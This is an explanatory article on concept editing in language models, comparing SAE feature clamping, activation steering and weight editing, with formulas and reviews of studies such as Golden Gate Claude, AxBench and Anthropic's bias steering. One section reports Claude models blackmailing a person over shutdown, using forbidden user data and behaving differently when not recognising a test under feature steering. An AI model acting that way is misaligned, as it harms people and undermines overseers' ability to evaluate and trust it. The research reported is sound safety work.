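# Editing a model through its interpretable concepts, compared with weight editing and activation steering

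## What a concept edit changes, and how it differs from steering and weight editing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its weights and activations determine what it does. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. The activations are lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token as it processes text.

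Most people who want a model to behave differently rewrite the prompt or train the model further, but they can also change its internal computation directly. Weight editing changes chosen parameters using a formula or a program, without ordinary retraining. Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. To make a concept edit, someone first finds the part of the model's internal state that represents a human-understandable concept, such as a language, a gender or the game of baseball, and then strengthens, weakens or removes that part.

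Concept edits are appealing because the editor knows, or thinks they know, what the altered unit stands for, and so should be able to predict what the change will do. The reliability of that prediction depends on how transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, store information and pass it on.

### The residual stream and the neurons that write to it

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. No layer replaces this vector. The attention block in each layer adds information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, adds a correction that depends only on the token's own vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

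r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of the attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of the MLP. The model computes its scores for the next token from the stream as it stands after the last layer.

For real sizes, take Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model whose weights an AI agent edited in an experiment by Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*. It has 28 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,536 numbers per token. Each layer's MLP has 8,960 hidden units, the neurons, which makes 250,880 in the whole model. Neuron i computes a single number from the stream, its activation aᵢ(x), and adds to the stream the vector

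aᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is one column of the MLP's output matrix. It is the same for every token, and only the amount it is multiplied by varies. The MLP's contribution is the sum of 8,960 such columns, each multiplied by its own amount. An editor can change the amount while the model runs, or change dᵢ itself by overwriting 1,536 weights.

All layers write into the same space, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 reaches every later layer just as the model's own additions do. This makes it possible to intervene using only vector addition.

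### Concepts as directions, and why the directions overlap

Researchers usually model a concept as a direction in this space, given by a vector d of length 1. The reading of an activation x along d is the dot product x·d, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that meaningful concepts correspond, at least approximately, to such directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for it going back to 2016, including experiments in which changing a single direction changed the model's output. The hypothesis may still be too simple, and some recent work, which *WAQS* (2026) reviews, models concepts as curved surfaces instead of straight lines. Correlation with a concept is also not enough to make a direction a representation of it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* requires a way to identify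 and interpret the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation serves in different contexts.

An edit along one concept's direction leaves the readings of all other concepts unchanged if their directions are perpendicular to it. However, a space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) studied a way around this limit called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the toy models fit in more concepts when each one occurred more rarely, but this caused some interference between them.

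Overlap between two concepts does harm only when it causes errors in a later layer, so concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. An edit removes that protection because it pushes activations along one direction on every token, often much harder than any natural text would. An overlap that is harmless in normal use can therefore cause errors after an edit.

Superposition remains a conjecture for large models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the "core hypotheses", along with the linear representation hypothesis.

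### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap in this way, single neurons need not line up with them, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things (the usual word is polysemantic). Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are the most common attempt to recover the underlying directions. An SAE is a second network, wide and only one hidden layer deep, which researchers train on activations collected from the model. In the form that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list z of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

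z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each d is a direction in the model's own space, and m, the number of directions, is much larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

in which ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of features that are not zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The sparsity penalty does the real work. With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to rebuild x, and the penalty favours those that use few directions at a time. Other designs reach the same end differently: *LangFIR* (2026) lists one that penalises the sum of the activations and another that keeps only the K largest. The SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments have about 131,000 features, of which around ten are active on a typical token.

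A feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction, its activation on each token and a label. The training objective doesn't include meaning, so a person or another language model adds the label afterwards by reading the texts on which the feature is active and writing down what they seem to share. This step deserves suspicion because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out, SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

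The rebuilt activation is never perfect either. What the dictionary misses is the reconstruction error

e = x − x̂

and it matters for editing in two ways. If an experimenter passed x̂ on to the next layer in place of x, the model would lose everything in e, whatever the edit was meant to do. And if part of a concept sits in e, no change to the features will touch it.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

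To add a direction, choose a strength c and replace the activation x by

x′ = x + c·d

Clamping sets one feature to a fixed value α whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the usual procedure: compute e, replace zⱼ by α, decode, and add e back. Written out, everything except one term cancels:

x′ = x + (α − zⱼ)·dⱼ

So clamping also adds a multiple of a direction. The multiple depends on the input because it equals α minus the feature's current value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same formula for several features at once, summing the differences, and reports a test of it. The experiment copied the values of five features from one sentence into another to change which verb form was more likely in the model's output. With standard SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the edit was computed correctly but succeeded on none of 512 prompts. The best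 of the variants succeeded on about 9%.

Ablation comes in two forms that people sometimes run together. Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero, which subtracts zⱼdⱼ. Ablating a direction means removing the whole of the activation's reading along it:

x′ = x − (x·d)·d

The two give the same result when all directions are perpendicular and the SAE reads them correctly, but different results when directions overlap.

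Let u and v be unit vectors for two different concepts, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. This is a substantial overlap, since two random directions in 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.026 in magnitude. It would suggest that the concepts are somehow related. Adding 4 units along u raises the reading along v by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, whatever the activation was before. Ablation that removes 4 units along u lowers the reading along v by 1.2.

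Whether that drop is damage depends on what the activation contained. Suppose the activation is x = 4u + 2v, so both concepts are present, with strengths 4 and 2. The overlap inflates the readings to 4.6 and 3.2.

| Operation on x = 4u + 2v | Reading along u | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Add 4 units along u | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Ablate the feature (subtract 4u) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Ablate the direction (subtract 4.6u) | 0 | 1.82 |

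Ablating the feature leaves exactly 2v, as intended, but a later layer that measures along u still gets a reading of 0.6 for the removed concept. Ablating the direction brings that reading to zero but also reduces the other concept's reading by 9%. No subtraction along u can avoid both the leftover reading and this loss. Ablating the feature also leaves exactly 2v only if the encoder recovers the strength 4 from a reading of 4.6, which is difficult when thousands of directions overlap.

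Something similar happens in image generators when developers remove a concept such as an artist's style. *RASteer* (2026) notes that methods that model only the concept being removed also suppress any other concept that shares directions with it.

However, the readings are not enough to predict how the model will behave. Models keep producing coherent text when their activations are perturbed. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found basins along steering directions, which are regions where later layers partly correct a disturbance. They found that steering takes effect by moving the activation from one basin into another. A stray shift of 1.2 might therefore vanish by the last layer, or it might be just enough to cross into another basin. They also found that adapting the steering strength to the basins switched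 a model from one language to another more reliably than a fixed push did, which is some evidence that the basins are real and not just an artifact of how the data were plotted.

### Three families of edit

Clamping reduces to adding a vector, so making a concept edit and applying a steering vector can be the same arithmetic. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on SAE research, adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation and calls this activation steering. The two approaches differ in where the direction comes from, whether anyone has checked its meaning, and whether the change depends on the concept being present.

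The commonest steering vector is a difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

This takes a few dozen examples and no second network. The vector contains everything that differs between the two sets, so if the polite examples are also longer, the politeness vector will contain some length. *Signatures of Steerability* describes this contamination, and *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites evidence that such directions pick up spurious features and generalise unreliably. As a useful control, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, also compute the vector after randomly shuffling the texts between the two sets, so that any remaining effect cannot come from the concept.

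A concept edit uses a unit that already had an interpretation before anyone decided to steer with it. The unit may be an SAE feature, an interpreted neuron, or a slot that the designers reserved for a named concept when they trained the model. The interpretation can be wrong, but researchers can test it separately, for instance by checking whether the unit is active on new texts about the concept and inactive on others. A steering vector computed as a difference in means can't be checked separately in this way, because it is defined only by the data that produced it.

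How each edit depends on the input follows from its formula. A constant steering vector changes the activation by the same amount at every token, whether or not the token is relevant. Clamping changes it most where the feature is furthest from α. Ablation does nothing where the concept is absent, provided the activation's component along the concept direction is zero there, so it alters unrelated text the least of these operations. These differences generally hold for the common methods, but some newer steering methods learn a gate that varies the strength from token to token.

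A weight edit replaces a parameter matrix W by

W′ = W + Δ

where Δ is zero almost everywhere or has some other simple form; the best-known methods for changing a single fact use a Δ of rank one. Koltcov and colleagues' agent, for example, changed at most 0.0084% of its model's weights when it tried to improve answers to differential equations. Afterwards the edit is part of the model. It costs nothing extra to run, and anyone who copies the file copies the edit too. Steering and clamping need code that intervenes at every step of generation, and they stop when the code stops, which makes them easy to undo and to combine.

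Weight editing and activation steering can overlap. *WAQS* describes how to ablate a direction in the weights by projecting it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that the model can no longer write along it. Changing a neuron's output vector dᵢ has an effect only in proportion to that neuron's activation, so some weight edits amount to steering conditional on the neuron's activation. A concept edit is still distinct from both because someone has identified what to change by its meaning.

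### Features or neurons

A neuron is part of the model itself, whereas an SAE feature belongs to a second network that approximates the model. For several years, most researchers thought neurons were useless as units of meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. Researchers challenged this view during 2026. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, had already compared the two units on subject-verb agreement and found that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control the model's choice of verb, which is about the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons' activations, and that choice alone made the circuits about a hundred times larger. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, splitting (one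 concept spread over several features) and absorption (a general feature failing to activate where a more specific one does).

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage or a random one.

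*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar view by looking at what neurons output. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds the name John to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This count is more relevant to editing than a count of neurons with unrelated inputs, because an edit changes what the neuron contributes.

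The objections so far concern scale and data. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9%. As the models in Google's Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons that a model has to keep on each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai adds that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, when the count includes the expert block that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, and whether they would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

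Neither reply shows that individual neurons are hard to read. Cammarata's 90% is the boldest and least tested number in the debate, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The difficulty for editing may instead be how many neurons have to change. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an editor could understand every neuron involved and still have to alter many of them.

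### What to ask of an edit

The usual baselines for these edits are prompting and fine-tuning, which are strong and need no access to a model's concepts. Prompting means asking the model for the behaviour. Fine-tuning means training it on examples, often with LoRA, a low-compute method that learns a small addition to the weights. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that any steering method that put a concept into the answers more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere. A-PSR, which learns a direction and a strength for each token, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lost an average of 0.12 on their normalised measures of side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen, who generally defend SAEs, think prompting is hard to match because developers train models to follow prompts, and they describe feature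 steering as "controlled damage".

Efficacy is how far the edit produces the intended change, and measuring it requires a metric that captures that change. Koltcov and colleagues told their agent to raise BLEU, a score for how closely the model's written answer matches a reference. On second-order differential equations, the score rose by 24 to 32%, but the share of correct solutions did not change. The edit had made the model write its formulas in the notation of the reference answers. The researchers could tell because they checked the mathematics separately, without giving the agent the results, and compared its edits with random ones of the same size.

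A change is general if it also holds for rewordings, other settings and the consequences of the edited content. For example, a model that has learned a new capital for a country should also place that country's parliament there. Yang and colleagues test one kind of generality by steering with vectors made from English examples and then prompting in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference-in-means vector had almost the same effect in the other languages as in English, a gain of 0.31 points. But the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages.

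Specificity is whether everything outside the intended change stays as it was. Papers on weight editing call this locality. In principle it covers everything else a model can do, but in practice researchers test only a sample, so a clean result means only that they found no side effects where they looked. Some side effects are improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering improved some unrelated scores, and that the gains disappeared or reversed when they flipped the vector's sign. If steering only added noise, the sign should make no difference, so they attributed these effects to entangled concepts.

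An edit may be specific, leaving neighbouring concepts alone, and still make the model worse overall, so it is worth measuring general ability separately. The standard check is to run broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and language before and after the edit, and to measure whether the model's text is still fluent and still answers the question.

A durable edit lasts through a long conversation and later fine-tuning, and withstands attempts to undo it. Steering lasts only while the code that applies it is running. A weight edit stays in the model file, but it may block only some of the ways the model can produce a behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge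 rather than remove it.

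## Changing the strength of single features in Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known feature edits in May 2024. Until then, researchers had trained SAEs mostly on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

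"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a point likely to contain abstract concepts. The SAEs learned dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The sparsity penalty was the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that factor, an SAE could have lowered the penalty while keeping the reconstruction the same, by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance. The remaining variance, up to 35%, was in the reconstruction error, which feature edits can't change. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly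 12 million that were.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on texts that nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers labelled it as a feature for the bridge. To check the label, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently matched the label, while weaker ones also came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The feature was also active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

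*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. A feature can respond most strongly to the bridge and still be active mostly on unrelated text if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strong activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

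They then clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping at that strength is almost the same as adding a constant steering vector. The feature's natural value lies between zero and its maximum, so the clamp adds between nine and ten times the maximum at every token, whatever the text is about.

For 24 hours that month, anyone could talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

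Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The intervention was precise in that it strengthened one chosen direction, but the model then mentioned the bridge in most replies, whether or not it was relevant. The edit had very high efficacy and poor specificity, as one would expect from a large push applied to every token.

Two less famous edits in the 2024 paper are better evidence than Golden Gate Claude that a feature can represent a concept's meaning. One feature was active on errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names in three programming languages and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the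 output the code would have given without the bug. The other feature was active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function computes a sum. In both cases the model worked out a consequence of the concept, whereas Golden Gate Claude mostly mentioned its subject. But these are a few selected examples, and the paper gives no failure rate for them.

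### Twenty-nine features and social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model. Esin Durmus and 15 co-authors added a constant amount of each feature's direction, using steering factors from −20 to 20. They ran every test on every feature so that they could see effects they had not been looking for.

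Two of the tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, measured ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, and PubMedQA covers medical research. A third test, BBQ, measured nine kinds of social bias in question answering. The researchers also used opinion questions about abortion and immigration that a language model had written. They sampled ten answers for each question.

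Accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that, in some cases until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared this range. The shared range suggests that the limit depends more on how strongly a feature is steered than on the concept it represents. The study tested only nine steering strengths, so the boundaries at −5 and 5 are rough.

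The table shows what happened inside this range, with changes in opinion answers given in percentage points.

| Feature, steered from −5 to 5 | What was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | up 50 points |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6 points |
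| A feature specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers | up 3.9 points |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47 points |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to nearly 0% |
| Political neutrality and independence | Anti-abortion answers | from 32% to 50% |

Several of these results fit the features' labels, but others do not. The gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, although it is not necessarily active on texts about age. The abortion feature affected immigration answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. The neutrality feature brought the model to an even split on abortion by increasing its anti-abortion answers, which could look like a failure to someone who wanted the feature to leave the model's politics unchanged.

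Two features lowered bias across all nine BBQ categories. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" had a similar effect but may have slightly reduced accuracy. These are the most useful edits in the study. They seem to change how the model answers in general rather than its associations with any one group, so they are less specific than the edits one would expect from the labels of the bias features.

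The study does not show that the SAE was worth training, because Anthropic did not compare it with difference-in-means steering, and ordinary prompting was about as effective and specific in a small preliminary comparison. Anthropic applied the steering to the user's question as well as the reply, so some of the effects may come from the model interpreting the question differently. A concurrent study of a Microsoft model, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also found that steering worked but lowered scores for factual recall and reasoning.

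### Why the label does not predict the effect

A feature's label is based on the texts on which the feature is active, and the SAE's training doesn't require the feature's effect on the output to match that label. A feature that is active on discussions of gender bias could make the model's answers more biased, less biased, or just more likely to bring up gender. Anthropic thinks something like the last effect may explain the higher gender score, because turning the feature up may make the model overemphasise gender, which BBQ counts as bias.

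Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both respond to the word "green" and to green-related contexts, and both are active when Claude reads a question about the colour of grass. The texts that activate them most strongly look alike, and both features directly raise the scores of green-related words. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern green as a number in web-page code. When the question was about the hex code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

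The researchers told the features apart by looking at which later features each one feeds into. They weighted each connection by how often its two features are active together, so that the ranking reflects what happens on ordinary text. They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

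| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Most strongly activating texts | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than chance when it used only the activating texts, which are what most labels are based on. There were only ten groups, and they were chosen to be hard, so this does not mean that labels in general are worthless. But even the fullest description was far from reliable, so anyone planning an edit still has to test it.

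In the same update, Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, while strengthening any of the others had no effect. Only the feature that led to blackmail had downstream connections to acting on desperation, as opposed to talking about it.

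### Damping the representation of being tested

That refusal illustrates a problem for safety testing. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. For the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tried to measure this effect by editing the model's recognition of tests.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", that grew stronger during training and were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

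Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives examples from audits in which another AI system acts out a scenario over many turns. In one, Claude had to train a content filter and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data out, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. In another, Claude ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. It normally called the scenario a test and stopped, but with the feature inhibited, it carried on and treated the harm as an acceptable trade-off.

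Across the audits, the model tended to misbehave more in settings where it talked less about being tested, but the trend was noisy. None of the edits made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than its predecessors Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. To check whether the features matter when nobody edits them, Anthropic collected 1,000 replies from an earlier snapshot of the model, ten for each of 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore explains at most a small part of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

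It is less clear what the edit removed. A feature for fake or suspicious content might represent "this is a test", or a more general wariness that makes a model hesitate over a dubious instruction in real use. Weakening that wariness would also produce misbehaviour. Anthropic makes the related point that awareness of being tested could remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategic deception.

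The auditors steered Claude Opus 4.6 with vectors computed from the difference between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts from nine alignment tests. In six of them, the model showed hardly any awareness of being tested, stated or internal, even without steering. In the other three, both stated and internal awareness fell steadily as the steering became stronger. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

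Steering has also been part of a released product. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the system card for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among the methods for making the model less effective at helping to build highly capable AI, and users would not be told. Anthropic has since modified the restriction.

### Editing a concept in words

An SAE limits the editor to the concepts in its dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder uses two language models. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained versions recover 60 to 80% of the variance.

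To make an edit, someone changes the description and runs the second model on both versions. If ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit are the two reconstructions, the steering vector is

Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig

which the researchers scale to a chosen fraction of the activation's length and add at a single token. Whatever the second model gets wrong about both descriptions cancels in the subtraction.

In their first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". They counted only about half of the attempts as successful, and some lines were odd,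 such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers' second test is more informative. The user asks for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the formula and averaged the vectors from five descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. Every reply was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model must have used the changed information to choose its answer.

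The behaviour Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited is fragile, however. It depends on small details of the prompt and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. The descriptions also contain many false details about the text, so an editor can change a claim that does not reflect anything in the activation. The researchers offer these edits as evidence that the descriptions have some causal connection to behaviour, and do not try to outperform other steering methods.

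### Swapping one concept for another

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that reaches a similar kind of edit without training a second network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" at a given layer is the one that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. The calculation starts from

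Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream at layer l and h_final the stream after the last layer. The derivative, a matrix called the Jacobian, records how a small change in the first affects the second. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 texts, then multiply by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for tokens. Each row of the result is the direction for one token.

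These directions are defined by their effect on the output, so they avoid some of the problems with labels based on activating texts. They cover only concepts with single-token names.

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions for the source and the target. The edit is

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse corrects for overlap between the two directions. For the activation 4u + 2v used earlier, whose readings were 4.6 and 3.2, it recovers the strengths 4 and 2, and the swap gives 2u + 4v. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays as it was. Overlap with a third concept remains uncorrected.

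The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that likewise depend on an unstated intermediate step, a swap produced the right new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's layers. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just because the spider direction contains some of "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

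The edits were weaker on generality. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The same swap of France for China changed the capital, the language and the continent, as a general edit should. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so an editor can partly predict whether a swap will work.

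Another experiment showed that a concept edit can change only some of the behaviour that depends on the concept. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The language of a text evidently affects Claude's behaviour through more than one pathway, and the swap changed only the one it uses to answer questions. Someone who tested the edit only by asking Claude questions would have thought it was complete.

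Broad ablation also showed that ability tests can miss side effects. At each token, across a band of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions, except those for words the model was about to write. Even the heaviest version barely changed MMLU scores, but accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, and translation and summarisation became much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5's. MMLU was one of the two ability tests in the social-bias study, so a steering factor that looked harmless in that study could still have damaged the model's reasoning.

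## AxBench: steering a model towards 500 concepts, method against method

Anthropic's experiments on Claude mostly looked at feature edits alone, so they could not show whether a simpler method would have worked as well. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares many methods on the same task of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. It covers 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are labels of SAE features at those layers, so each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. Methods that need training data get 144 examples per concept.

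The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for responding to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of them is zero. Half of the instructions serve to choose a steering strength for the concept, and the other half to measure the score.

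Jørgensen and Hansen print some rated answers from Gemma 2 9B. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" as "Bonsoir", then warned the user about drinking too much. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2, 0 and 1, so its harmonic mean is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1. AxBench therefore penalises steering that ruins the answer, but it doesn't test what happens to the model's other abilities.

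### The methods and their scores

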